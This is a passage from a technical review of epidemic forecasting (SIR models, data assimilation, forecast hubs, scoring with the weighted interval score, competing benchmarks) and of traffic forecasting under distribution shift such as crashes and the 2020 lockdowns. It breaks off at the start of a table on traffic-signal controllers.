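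Suppose a city of one million has 700,000 susceptible residents and 1,000 infectious ones, with β = 0.395 and γ = 0.25. On the first day, about 277 people catch the disease (0.395 × 0.7 × 1,000) and 250 recover, so the number of infectious people rises to 1,027. At that rate, the number grows by about 20% per week.

Growth slows because each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person. The number of infectious people peaks when β·S/N falls to γ, which in this city happens when 63% of residents are still susceptible. By then about 67,000 more people have caught the disease. The main advantage of the SIR model is that it can forecast this peak, which a rule that extends recent growth would never do.

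The model's weakness is that it oversimplifies by assuming that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and that β stays constant. In reality, contact falls when schools close for holidays or people stay at home because they hear that influenza is going round. Forecasters also cannot count susceptible people directly, so they have to infer S from the case counts.

### How small errors grow

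If a city has 100 cases this week and cases grow by a factor of 1.2 per week, it will have 207 cases in four weeks. If they grow by a factor of 1.4, it will have 384.

| Weekly growth | Now | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 |
| × 1.4 | 100 | 140 | 196 | 274 | 384 |

The second figure is 17% higher than the first after one week and 85% higher after four, but the difference is hard to detect early on. Even if cases occurred independently, a weekly count that averages 120 would typically vary by about 11 in either direction. Infections cluster in households and schools, which makes counts vary more, so a single week's count of 130 would fit either growth rate.

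In the SIR example, raising β by 8%, from 0.395 to 0.427, changes the weekly growth factor from 1.2 to 1.4. It also raises the number of people who catch the disease before the peak from 67,000 to about 115,000. Traffic forecasts get less accurate further ahead too, but their error is limited because the speed on a road can only vary between a standstill and free flow, and it usually returns to its daily pattern within hours.

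### Earlier forecasts for New York and Sweden

Forecasters can limit this growth in error by correcting the simulation every week as new data arrive, a method known as data assimilation. Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, applied it to a relative of the SIR model in which immunity wears off, transmission depends on humidity, and commuters carry infection between areas. They started 500 simulations with different values for β, S and the other unknowns. Each week they moved the simulations' average towards the latest observation:

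new estimate = (V_obs · simulated value + V_sim · observed value) / (V_obs + V_sim)

V_obs is the variance of the observation, which measures its noise, and V_sim is the variance among the simulations. If the simulations average 1.0% of emergency visits, the observed figure is 1.4% and the variances are equal, the new estimate is 1.2%. If the observation's variance is four times that of the simulations, the new estimate is 1.08%. The method also adjusts the unobserved quantities. For example, if simulations with more susceptible people tended to produce higher visit counts, an unexpectedly high count raises the estimate of S. Running the corrected simulations forward produces the forecast.

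Yang and colleagues tested the system on seven outbreaks between 2008 and 2013. It forecast when influenza would reach a given level, and they counted a forecast as accurate if it was off by no more than a week. When the predicted date was one week away, 82% of forecasts were accurate for a level typical of the start of a season (0.25% of emergency visits), but only 28.5% were accurate for a level typical of a peak (2%).

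The researchers also measured whether information from neighbouring areas improved the forecasts. Influenza rose and fell almost together in the city's five boroughs, and linking them through commuter flows raised the accuracy of onset forecasts by 1.8 percentage points. Among 42 smaller neighbourhoods, links raised onset accuracy by 4 points but lowered accuracy for the outbreak's length by 1.3 points and for its total size by 2.4 points. They suggest that the model misrepresented how neighbourhoods affect one another, or that noise in one neighbourhood's small counts spread to the forecasts for others.

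*Nowcasting (Short-Term Forecasting) of Influenza Epidemics in Local Settings, Sweden, 2008–2019* (Spreco, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a simpler method in three urban Swedish counties, mostly on live data. The method signalled the start of an epidemic when diagnosed cases crossed a threshold. It forecast the peak date from calls about fever to a nurses' telephone line, because changes in those calls preceded changes in diagnoses by about 14 days.

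In six of the nine ordinary seasons, the method dated the start to within a week in all three counties. In the other three seasons, it did so in two counties. Forecasts of the peak date were poor in 2010–11 but mostly within a week from 2012–13 on. Staff in these counties had previously identified the peak 10 to 14 days late, so even a forecast that was a week out was an improvement. Forecasts of the peak's height were least accurate in Scania, where they were poor in five of the nine seasons. Spreco and colleagues think the cause may be that Scania's residents mix with people from a neighbouring metropolitan area. Copenhagen is just across the water, and data from Scania alone would miss infections that commuters bring back.

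### Models that learn from past seasons

Many current models forecast from patterns in past data, without equations for transmission. One common type, gradient-boosted quantile regression, builds its forecast from a long series of small decision trees. The first tree might sort past weeks by whether emergency visits had just risen by more than 10% and assign a forecast to each group. Each later tree corrects part of the error left by the trees before it.

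Quantile regression means that the trees forecast percentiles instead of a single best guess. To forecast percentile q, written as a number between 0 and 1, training minimises the following penalty, where y is the outcome and f the forecast:

- q · (y − f) if the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − q) · (f − y) if the outcome is below it

For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each percentage point by which the forecast f is too low and 0.1 for each point by which it is too high. Raising f slightly therefore reduces the average penalty as long as 0.9 times the chance of an outcome above f exceeds 0.1 times the chance of one below it. The two products are equal when 90% of outcomes fall below f, so the average penalty is lowest when f is the 90th percentile. Repeating the procedure for the 10th and 50th percentiles gives the lower end of an 80% interval and the median.

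Such a model needs data from past seasons to learn from, and most health departments have only a few seasons of it. A time-series foundation model needs less local data because its developers have already trained it on a very large number of unrelated series. A health department supplies its own recent figures and receives a forecast with little or no further training. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on epidemic data. General training can teach a model how series tend to rise, level off and repeat, but not how many people in a particular city are still susceptible.

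Hybrid models combine learning with transmission equations. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, built several by adding a second branch to a neural network. The branch estimates β and γ from recent data, runs the SIR equations forward and produces its own forecast. Training then minimises a combined error:

total error = error of the main forecast + λ · error of the SIR forecast

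λ sets how much weight the SIR branch receives. The branch is meant to steer the network towards patterns that an epidemic could produce. Where transmission equations helped, they often reduced the error by 5 to 15%. Two simpler changes, adding the day of the week or week of the year and leaving zeros and extreme values out of training, sometimes reduced it by more than 20%. However, adding any one of these techniques without first testing it on the same model and dataset made the forecasts worse more often than better.

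### Testing on the data as first reported

Backfill can make a model look more accurate in a test than it is in use. Suppose true admissions in the last three weeks were 100, 120 and 144, but on the day of the forecast hospitals have reported only 80% of the latest week's. The forecaster sees 100, 120 and 115. A model that projects the latest percentage change forward would forecast 110 for next week, a decline, although admissions are growing by 20% a week. If researchers test the same model a year later on the completed figures, it forecasts 173, which will look accurate if admissions kept growing at that rate.

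A fair test therefore requires saved copies of the figures as they stood on each forecast date. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University keeps an archive of this kind for epidemic data. *Delphi Group Uses Data To Forecast the Flu and Other Epidemics* (Federoff, 2026) reports that the archive preserves each version of the data as originally reported and covers more than 1,600 indicators, including insurance claims, laboratory results and search trends. Roni Rosenfeld, who co-founded the group, says, "If you train a forecasting model on finalized and cleaned-up data, you're cheating." Training on provisional data also helps in practice, because the model can learn how far first reports usually fall short of the final figures.

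How much counts are later revised depends on the data source. Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, report that 94% of revisions to states' weekly influenza admissions in the first season, and 83% in the second, changed the count by fewer than ten. A change of ten hardly matters in a state with hundreds of admissions a week, but it could turn a rise into a fall in a city with 30.

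### Scoring forecasts that come with intervals

Mean absolute error, the usual measure for traffic, scores only a single number. The weighted interval score (WIS) also takes account of the prediction intervals. Its main ingredient is the interval score. For an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α, and an outcome y, the score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

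If y is inside the interval, the second term is zero and the score is just the width. The WIS combines the scores of K intervals with the error of the median, m:

WIS = [ ½ · |y − m| + Σ (α/2) · IS ] / (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast for influenza's share of emergency visits has a median of 6% and an 80% interval from 4% to 8%, and the outcome is 10%. An 80% interval should miss the outcome one time in five, so α is 0.2. The interval is 4 points wide and the outcome lies 2 points above it, so the interval score is 4 + (2/0.2) × 2 = 24. The WIS is (0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 24) / 1.5, or about 2.9. The table compares this forecast with two others that have the same median.

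| 80% interval | WIS if the outcome is 6% | WIS if the outcome is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8% | 0.27 | 2.93 |
| 2 to 10% | 0.53 | 1.87 |
| None (exactly 6%) | 0 | 4 |

Under the weighted interval score (WIS), a narrow interval scores better than a wide one only when the forecast is close to the outcome. A forecaster can't gain in the long run by overstating or understating uncertainty. The WIS is in the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error when a forecast has no interval.

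This makes raw scores hard to compare between years. The average WIS of FluSight's ensemble rose from 13.9 admissions in 2021–22 to 51.7 in 2022–23, largely because far more people were in hospital with influenza. Mathis and colleagues therefore also report the relative WIS, a model's score compared with the baseline's on the same forecasts. The ensemble's relative WIS improved slightly, from 0.82 to 0.77, meaning its score was 18% better than the baseline's in the first season and 23% better in the second.

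### Forecast hubs and ensembles

FluSight is a forecast hub, a shared project to which teams submit forecasts in one format before the outcome is known. This prevents teams from adjusting a model after seeing the result. It also solves the backfill problem, since a live forecast can only use the data that existed at the time. The hub combines the submissions into an ensemble. A simple way is to take the median of the teams' forecasts for each percentile. If three teams put the 90th percentile at 7%, 8% and 12%, the ensemble puts it at 8%.

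In 2021–22, only 5 of the 21 eligible team models had a better relative WIS than the baseline, and in 2022–23, 11 of 16 did. The often-quoted figures of 6 out of 23 and 12 out of 18 count the ensemble among the models that beat the baseline and include both the ensemble and the baseline in the total. Both seasons had unusual timing, and teams had little past data on hospital admissions, which were a new target for FluSight.

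No type of model was clearly best. In 2022–23, mechanistic models, which simulate transmission, ranked first and third among the models, and a statistical model from Carnegie Mellon ranked second. The Carnegie Mellon model was the only one to beat the ensemble in both seasons. The only entry classed purely as artificial intelligence or machine learning was about 2% better than the baseline.

The ensemble came second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. Its main strength was consistency. It did at least as well as the baseline in 47 of 52 states and territories in the first season and in all of them in the second, which no single model matched. A health department can't know in October which model will be best in March, so a method that is rarely bad is valuable.

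Its intervals were too narrow, however, and increasingly so at longer horizons. The table shows how often its 95% intervals contained the outcome.

| Season | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89.3% | 86.1% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| 2022–23 | 85.8% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 77.9% |

These averages include many quiet weeks. In the worst week of 2022–23, when admissions were rising steeply, the one-week intervals contained the outcome in only 29% of places.

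Combining more models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to be wrong at the same time. If N equally accurate, unbiased models have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average correlation of about 0.6 among models that forecast COVID-19 cases for the US hub. They attribute this to shared methods and data, since most teams relied on the same counts of cases, admissions and deaths. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. Averaging 28 models would cut the typical error by 81% if their errors were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.6, 28 models cut it by 22% and five models by 18%.

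In the hub's first year and a half, the COVID-19 ensemble's error was 34% below that of a last-value baseline. The best single model's error was 33% below the baseline's, and the median model's was 13% below. The ensemble was therefore a large improvement over a model that a city might have picked at the time, although Dudley and Eisenberg take its small margin over the best model as a sign that it underperformed. They recommend rewarding teams for models that fail in different ways from the rest.

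### Local forecasts for 173 metropolitan areas

Most hub forecasts cover whole states. In June 2026, Kim and colleagues published local forecasts of influenza's share of emergency visits for 173 metropolitan health service areas, each with more than 250,000 residents. They made these forecasts with gradient-boosted quantile regression and compared them with forecasts that used only state-level data.

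| Horizon | Areas where the local forecast was better | Average change in WIS | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 98.8% | 39.2% lower | 76.7% lower to 5.9% lower |
| 2 weeks | 90.8% | 19.6% lower | 59.5% lower to 6.3% higher |
| 3 weeks | 78.6% | 11.4% lower | 44.9% lower to 11.7% higher |

Local forecasts did no better than state-based ones in 2 areas at one week ahead and in 37 at three weeks ahead. Their advantage was largest in areas with a small share of their state's population, and it increased with the number of metropolitan areas in the state. This makes sense, because a state figure that averages many cities is a poor guide to any one of them. A city with a large share of its state's population largely determines the state figure, so a local forecast improves less on the state-based one there.

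The comparison shows that local data help, but it shows less clearly how much the model adds. Suppose influenza accounts for 8% of emergency visits in a city and 4% in its state. A forecast based on the state figure starts 4 percentage points too low, while one that repeats the city's latest value starts at the correct level. Some of the 39% advantage at one week may come from knowing the current local level, which would also explain why the advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead. Comparing the model with a forecast that repeats the city's latest value would separate the benefit of the model from that of knowing the local level.

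This retrospective test allowed training on later seasons, which helped both the local and the state-based forecasts. It therefore probably affects their absolute accuracy more than the comparison between them. In live use, late reports and chance variation would affect local forecasts more, because they are based on fewer visits.

The Flu MetroCast Hub, which Dudley and Eisenberg described in January 2026 as still in development, applies the FluSight approach at this local scale. It is closely linked to the 173-area study by Kim and colleagues, because Nicholas Reich, who co-wrote that study, runs the laboratory that hosts the hub's dashboard. Scores from the hub's live forecasts would be stronger evidence than the retrospective study if they included a local baseline and covered at least one steep rise in flu.

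### Two benchmarks that disagree

Two large comparisons of models on public epidemic data, both published in May 2026, reached opposite conclusions about the simplest forecast, which repeats the last observed value. In SpatialEpiBench, by Lyu and colleagues, every model beat this baseline less than half the time. In EpiCastBench, by Panja and colleagues, foundation models had the lowest errors, and the "naive" forecast, which the paper describes as repeating the last observation, had the highest median error.

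| | SpatialEpiBench | EpiCastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 11 datasets, 10 of them from the COVID-19 years | 40 datasets on 8 diseases, 21 of them on COVID-19 |
| Models | 11 graph networks, a linear model, ARIMA, last value | 2 foundation models, 12 other learned models, naive forecast |
| Training | From scratch every 8 time steps, on the latest 100 observations | Default settings, 50 passes through the training data; foundation models need no such training |
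| Horizons | 1 to 28 days, or 1 to 4 weeks | 7 to 30 days, 4 to 12 weeks, or 6 to 24 months |
| Measures | Nine, including root mean squared error and share of forecasts that beat the last value | Four, including root mean squared error and an error scaled by past changes |

The graph networks in SpatialEpiBench included DCRNN, STGCN and Graph WaveNet, all three also used in traffic forecasting. They received each region's recent history and a map of which regions border each other. On weekly influenza-like illness in the United States, no model beat a forecast that simply repeated the last value at one week ahead, though some did slightly at four. During outbreaks, all the models forecast too little growth, and almost none beat repeating the last value, even though that method never forecasts a rise.

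Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Lyu and colleagues tested no foundation models and Panja and colleagues tested no graph networks. It is quite possible that graph networks do worse than the last value and foundation models do better. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DLinear, a simple linear model, appears in both benchmarks. It does worse than the last value in SpatialEpiBench but has a better average rank than the naive forecast in EpiCastBench (8.8 against 10.3 out of 15 for short-term forecasts).

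The most likely explanation for this reversal is that the naive forecast in EpiCastBench doesn't actually repeat the last value. For COVID-19 cases in Czech regions, its root mean squared error over the short horizon is 217 cases a day, while most other models have errors of around 1 or 2. Errors that small are only possible if cases were very low and steady, which is when repeating the last value works well. Forecasting the average of the whole series, including the pandemic's peaks, would give an error more like 217. The benchmark's Transformer, a neural network that seems to have learned little from this dataset, has almost the same error, 221, and the two forecasts' errors are also close on the Belgian and Irish data. Checking the published code should settle the question. Until someone does, EpiCastBench's results are weak evidence that foundation models beat a last-value forecast.

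The choice of test period matters too. Lyu and colleagues made forecasts at successive points throughout each series, during outbreaks and between them. Panja and colleagues describe their evaluation as both fixed-origin and rolling, but their error formulas cover a single stretch after the training data. If that stretch is the end of each series, the short-term test for US influenza covers the four weeks up to 20 September 2020, outside the influenza season and during a pandemic. Several of the COVID-19 series end in 2023 or 2024, when few cases were being recorded. Good results on such data would be weak evidence of how a model performs in a rising wave.

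SpatialEpiBench has a different weakness, which is that it may underrate neural networks. At each retraining, the models had 100 observations, of which 80 were for training and 20 for checking progress. In the standard Los Angeles traffic test, DCRNN had about 24,000 time steps for training. In weekly influenza data, 100 observations cover less than two years, and so include two winters at most. Lyu and colleagues chose a short window to imitate practice in public health, where old data can quickly become misleading. Even so, their results show that graph networks do badly with little data, but not necessarily that they are unsuited to epidemics.

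Differences in forecast horizon and error measure explain less of the disagreement between the two benchmarks. A naive forecast, which repeats the last value, should get worse over longer horizons, but in EpiCastBench it had the highest median error even at the shortest one. Both benchmarks report root mean squared error, and they disagree on that measure too.

The foundation models may also have been trained on some of the data used to test them, because EpiCastBench uses public series such as US COVID-19 counts from *The New York Times*. A model trained on those series would partly be reproducing known outcomes instead of forecasting them. Panja and colleagues report no check for this. They describe TimesFM's training data as a mixture of real and synthetic series and Chronos-2's as synthetic. If that description is complete, overlap can't explain why Chronos-2 had the best average rank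 at the short and medium horizons. Its lead over the other learned models may therefore be real, despite the problems with the baseline. Those other models ran on default settings, though, and careful tuning might narrow the gap.

A third benchmark, *IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a model's performance depends a good deal on the setting. *IDOBE* divided a century of records into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases and tested 11 models one to four weeks ahead, scoring them with a version of the WIS. A group of relatively simple neural networks that includes N-BEATS gave the most robust results, whereas in EpiCastBench N-BEATS had the worst average rank of all 15 models at the short horizon. *IDOBE* also found that statistical methods such as ARIMA had a slight edge before an outbreak's peak, when a warning is most useful.

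Lyu and colleagues also tested whether graph networks would forecast more accurately if they made better use of information about neighbouring regions. They used TusoAI, a system that uses a language model to write and test forecasting code. In 24 hours it tried more than 250 ways of using this information on the influenza data. The resulting model was more accurate than repeating the last value on 6 of the 11 datasets. When the researchers removed everything related to neighbours, accuracy often improved, so the gains had come from better handling of each region's own history. Shared borders may be a poor guide to how a disease travels, since two US states can share a long border that few people cross, and airline routes connect cities a thousand miles apart.

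A direct test of the two benchmarks' claims would run Chronos-2, TimesFM and a verified last-value baseline through SpatialEpiBench's rolling procedure. It would use figures as first reported, and only from weeks after the foundation models' release, so that the outcomes could not have been in their training data. A city health department could run a small version on its own emergency-visit data, since the foundation models need little or no training and the last-value baseline needs none.

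## What happens to traffic forecasts when conditions change?

Traffic forecasts are most accurate when traffic follows the patterns in the training data. Rush-hour congestion, even when heavy, is one of those patterns because it returns every weekday. Engineers call it recurrent congestion. Non-recurrent congestion comes from crashes, storms and other irregular events. *Traffic Congestion Awareness and On-Demand Distribution in Vehicular Delay-Tolerant Networks in California* (2026) notes that research on non-recurrent congestion still focuses much more on detecting such events after they happen than on forecasting how the congestion will spread and how long it will last. *Towards Resilient Transportation* (2025) cites figures for State Route 520 in Seattle, where incidents and bad weather can lengthen travel times by up to 43%.

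### Causes of shift

| Cause | What changes | Usual kind of shift | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or sudden closure | The same flow now produces a queue | Concept drift | Minutes to hours |
| Rain, snow or flooding | Drivers slow down at the same traffic volume | Concept drift, or covariate shift if the model has a weather input and enough past storms | Hours to days |
| Large event | Heavy traffic at an unusual hour | Covariate shift, or concept drift if the model relies on the clock | Hours |
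| New road or toll | Drivers choose different routes | Concept drift | Permanent |
| Failed sensor | Readings no longer match the road | Concept drift | Until repair |
| False location data | Readings no longer match the road | Concept drift | As long as someone sends them |
| Lockdown | Less traffic, and different trips at different times | Both | Months, with some lasting effects |

As with lane closures, the kind of shift depends on the model's inputs. *Fast adaptation of spatio-temporal traffic prediction to temporal pattern shift* (Chen, 2024) points out that extreme weather can cut speeds while the density of vehicles rises. A model without weather data would treat that density as it would on a dry day and forecast too high a speed. A concert is easier to prepare for because the city knows the date in advance, but the model needs an input for it and some past concerts to learn from.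 After a new road or toll, part of the old record is permanently out of date. Drivers who used to pass detector A and then detector B may now leave the road in between, so queues at B no longer have the same relation to traffic at A.

Failed sensors and false location data cause a different problem, because the road itself may be normal. If a detector sticks at 60 km/h, the last-value baseline keeps forecasting 60 km/h, and an operator who checks the forecasts against the same detector will find no error.

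*ST-GFM* includes an experiment that bears partly on sensor failure. Randomly removing half the road-map links between detectors, with the trained network otherwise unchanged, raised the one-hour error by only 1.4% in Los Angeles and 3.1% in the Bay Area. This suggests that the network tolerates a faulty map, although it also had a second set of links, learned from data, which the experiment left in place. Every detector kept reporting, so the experiment did not test the loss of readings that occurs when a sensor fails.

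False location data can distort traffic speeds estimated from phones. Suppose three cars, each carrying one phone, are driving down a street at 50 km/h while someone pushes a cart holding 60 phones at 4 km/h. A plain average over all 63 phones gives a speed of 6.2 km/h, which looks like a severe jam. A graph network could then spread the error to neighbouring streets, because it uses queues in one place to predict queues nearby. A navigation service can filter out implausible groups of phones, but comparing the estimate with data from a camera or road detector is a more direct check.

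### A crash at 15:00

Suppose a model predicts 60 km/h on a main road at 15:00, and a crash just before then cuts the speed to 15 km/h until 15:40. The table compares three forecasts, each issued five minutes ahead. The blended forecast gives 60% of the weight to the latest reading and 40% to the typical speed for that time of day.

| Time | Actual speed | Typical speed | Last value | Blended forecast |
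|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 15 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 15:05 to 15:35 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 33 |
| 15:40 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 33 |
| 15:45 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

All three forecasts are off by 45 km/h when the crash happens. The last-value baseline corrects itself at the next reading, while the blended forecast stays 18 km/h too high for more than half an hour. Training can push a neural network towards a similar compromise, even though it doesn't use fixed weights like these. If most speed dips in the training data were brief, forecasting a return to normal reduces the average error, but it is the wrong response to a blocked lane.

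The last value loses this advantage in forecasts further ahead. At 15:30 it gives 15 km/h for 16:30, when the road has been clear for 50 minutes. A good forecast that far ahead would require an estimate of how long the crash will take to clear, which recent speeds alone don't provide.

Average errors hide such failures. If a model's error is 2 km/h in 98% of intervals and 12 km/h in the other 2%, or about half an hour a day, its average error is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 12 = 2.2 km/h. The root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, is still only 2.6 km/h.

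This also affects which model a city would choose. Halving the error in the bad intervals, from 12 to 6, would lower the average from 2.2 to 2.08. Cutting the error in the ordinary intervals from 2 to 1.8, a change the control room would hardly notice, would lower the average to 2.0. A traffic department that ranked models by average error would prefer the second improvement.

### The incident test on PEMS-BAY

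In *Spectrally-Regularized Graph Network with Disruption-Aware Training for Out-of-Distribution Robust Traffic Forecasting*, Nguyen and Le (2026) tested models on real incidents. They used the 325 Bay Area motorway detectors in PEMS-BAY but forecast flow instead of speed, up to 30 minutes ahead. They took 3,876 incidents in the same area and period from California Highway Patrol records and kept the 996 in which measured flow fell at least 30% below its historical level. A filter meant to remove sensor failures left 852 for the main test. The models received only readings from before each incident and had to forecast a period that included its start.

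The comparison covered the historical average and ten neural networks, including SRGNet, the researchers' own design. The table gives root mean squared errors, and its last column covers only the 20% of detectors that the incidents affected most.

| Model | Ordinary test | Incidents | Increase | Most affected detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRGNet | 0.312 | 0.675 | 116% | 0.987 |
| DCRNN | 0.311 | 0.685 | 120% | 1.085 |
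| Graph WaveNet | 0.300 | 0.666 | 122% | 1.045 |
| M3-Net | 0.323 | 0.731 | 127% | 1.181 |
| D2STGNN | 0.309 | 0.705 | 128% | 1.186 |
| Lite-STGNN | 0.339 | 0.796 | 135% | 1.372 |
| STAEformer | 0.320 | 0.796 | 149% | 1.409 |
| Historical average | 0.424 | 1.019 | 140% | 1.849 |
| IGSTGNN | 0.516 | 0.738 | 43% | 1.221 |
| GCN | 0.535 | 1.513 | 183% | 2.503 |
| STGCN | 0.531 | 1.629 | 207% | 2.418 |

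Nguyen and Le count a model as competitive if its ordinary error is below 0.35. The error of all seven competitive models more than doubled, with the smallest increase, 116%, in SRGNet. IGSTGNN's error rose by only 43% because its ordinary error was already high, and it did worse than DCRNN during incidents.

The paper reports these errors on a normalised scale and does not give the factor needed to convert them into vehicles per hour. One unit is probably one standard deviation of flow, since errors as large as 2.5 would make little sense on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, SRGNet's typical error grew from about a third of a standard deviation to two thirds, and to a full standard deviation at the most affected detectors.

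Forecasts made before a crash can't be expected to anticipate it. A second test is more informative because the models' inputs included the start of the fall in flow. Across its 990 incidents, SRGNet's error was 0.705, Graph WaveNet's 0.688 and DCRNN's 0.706, all slightly higher than in the first test. The historical average, which does not use recent readings, had the same error in both tests, so the two sets of incidents were probably about equally unusual. The networks therefore seem to have gained little from early evidence of the disruption. Nguyen and Le did not include a last-value baseline, so it is unclear whether repeating the reduced flow would have worked better.

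The comparison counted an incident as verified only if flow was far below its historical level, which guaranteed that the historical average would do badly. The crash may not have caused the shortfall, since a public holiday could also reduce flow by 30%. If flow was already low before some of the incidents, the networks' inputs would have reflected that. This might explain why eight of the ten networks stayed well ahead of the historical average without any information about the crash. The other two, GCN and STGCN, did much worse than the historical average.

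SRGNet has several features meant to make it robust, including training on artificial drops in flow. In a shorter experiment, Nguyen and Le removed these features one at a time. Leaving out the artificial drops made no difference to the error during incidents, and a version without any of these features did slightly better than the full network (0.677 against 0.703). That version still built its forecast by adding a predicted change to the last observed flow, which is the last-value baseline's forecast. Starting from that value may account for much of SRGNet's good result near the crashes.

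### Weekends in Los Angeles

Traffic is harder to forecast in unfamiliar conditions, but a change in conditions can also make forecasting easier. *ST-GFM* compares errors on weekends with errors on the full test set, which consists mostly of weekdays. The table shows mean absolute errors, in miles per hour, for forecasts one hour ahead. The paper does not report a weekend figure for its own network on PEMS-BAY.

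| | METR-LA, all days | METR-LA, weekends | PEMS-BAY, all days | PEMS-BAY, weekends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 5.15 | 5.07 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| Historical average | 4.19 | 3.49 | 2.63 | 1.70 |
| ST-GFM network | 3.11 | 2.58 | 1.58 | not reported |

On METR-LA, the network's error fell by 17% at weekends. The historical average's error fell by almost exactly as much, so the network's advantage over that baseline stayed at about 26%. The network improved because weekend traffic was easier to predict. This is weak evidence that it forecasts well when conditions change, especially since its training data also included weekends.

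Weekday rush hours would be a harder test. The researchers measured how much the ups and downs in the past hour's speeds differed from the training average. The differences were largest at weekday peaks, when queues form and clear within the hour, but the researchers did not measure forecast accuracy separately for those hours.

### The 2020 lockdowns

Lockdowns changed traffic everywhere at once and for months. Google reported in *Google Maps 101*, a 2020 post, that worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% when the lockdowns began.

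The Traffic4cast competition of 2021 tested how well models trained on earlier traffic handled this change. Entrants received six months of 2019 data for Berlin, Chicago, Istanbul and Melbourne, then forecast traffic up to an hour ahead for 100 one-hour slots in 2020. *Traffic4cast at NeurIPS 2021* (Eichenberger, Neun and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the winning entries coped with the shift and seemed to need only the past hour's traffic and the road map. This makes sense if the change was largely covariate shift. The roads carried fewer vehicles, but the past hour's readings already reflected that, and traffic still moved along the same streets in much the same way.

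*Solving Traffic4Cast Competition with U-Net and Temporal Domain Adaptation* (Konyakhin, Lukashina and Shpilman, 2021) describes the third-place entry, which applied U-Net, a network designed for images, to maps of each city's traffic. Its mean squared error averaged 51.7 across the four cities on held-out data from 2019 and 49.7 on the 2020 test. Traffic was lighter in 2020, which makes errors smaller, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the forecasts improved. A fairer test would compare the 2019 model with one trained on 2020 data.

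Two more elaborate versions of the network beat the plain one on 2019 data by up to 4%, in every city where the researchers tested them. On the 2020 data they did slightly worse than the plain one, with errors of 49.8 and 50.6. These differences are small, but the order reversed, so the model that does best on last year's data may not be the best one for a city to use when conditions change.

A simple rule can also use the last hour to correct an outdated average. *Traffic Forecasting on Traffic Moving Snippets* (2021) describes one for the same competition. The rule starts from the 2019 average for the city, weekday and time, compares the past hour's traffic with the 2019 average for that hour, and shifts the forecast accordingly.

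#### Lasting changes

Some of the changes outlasted the restrictions. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared pedestrian counts across Melbourne, and the electricity use of a building complex in its business district, before, during and after the first lockdown. Both changed sharply when the lockdown began, and neither fully returned to its earlier pattern after it ended. Neither measures road traffic, but fewer people in city-centre offices would probably also mean fewer or differently timed car trips.

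The relation between inputs and traffic changed as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Traffic Congestion Prediction* (2026) fitted models to congestion in a Californian business district before, during and after lockdown. The number of new COVID-19 cases significantly influenced the best model's predictions during and after lockdown. A model trained before the pandemic could not have learned this relation, because its training data contained no cases.

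Li (2026), in *Estimation and Prediction of Urban Traffic Flows in Response to Global Pandemic*, forecast hourly traffic flows in Glasgow up to six hours ahead, using data from October 2019 to September 2023. Every model had lower errors on the data from June 2022 onwards than on the full record, which may suggest that the disruption hurt forecasts. Li attributes the lower errors to more stable traffic after the pandemic and concludes that foundation models can forecast well during disruptions too.

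The design of the test casts doubt on that conclusion. Li split each dataset chronologically and tested on the last fifth. For the full record, that fifth begins in mid-December 2022, six months into the post-pandemic period as the thesis defines it, so neither test would contain any lockdown traffic. The models Li trained may have done worse on the full record because they learned from patterns that no longer applied. The foundation models had no such training, so their errors may differ between the two tests because one test period included a winter and the other ran only from late June to September.

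#### How Google changed its models

Navigation services have to decide how quickly to discard old traffic patterns. Google Maps combines live speeds with historical patterns to estimate traffic 10 to 50 minutes into a journey (DeepMind, 2020). After the lockdowns began, Google changed its models to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones.

This adjustment increases random error because four weeks contain only four Monday mornings, compared with 52 in a year. If Mondays vary independently around a stable pattern, an average of four has about 3.6 times as much random error as an average of 52. The extra error is worth accepting when travel has changed permanently or is still changing, but in a stable year, using only recent weeks discards useful data.

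The adjustment also matters more on roads where forecasts depend heavily on past traffic. According to Google's developer documentation, its predictions rely more on historical patterns for distant parts of a long route and for roads with few live signals. An outdated pattern can therefore persist longest on quiet streets, where few phones supply data to correct it.

### Signal controllers and unfamiliar traffic

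A wrong forecast can also lead to badly timed traffic lights. Some experimental signal controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error in a simulator and is rewarded for keeping queues short. The network learns to estimate how much future reward each choice of green light will bring. This estimate contains an implicit traffic forecast, because the reward depends on which vehicles arrive next.

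*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) compared three such controllers at one simulated junction. All four authors are affiliated with the company Virtual Traffic Lights. One controller was trained specifically for each test pattern. Another, MetaLight, learns from a range of traffic patterns and then adapts to a new one in about two minutes, compared with about two hours for full training. The third was trained for a single pattern and used on the rest without adaptation. In the first three scenarios, the share of vehicles making each turn differed more from the training data. In the last two, total traffic was 30% heavier. The table shows average travel times in seconds.

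| Scenario | Trained for this traffic | MetaLight | No adaptation |
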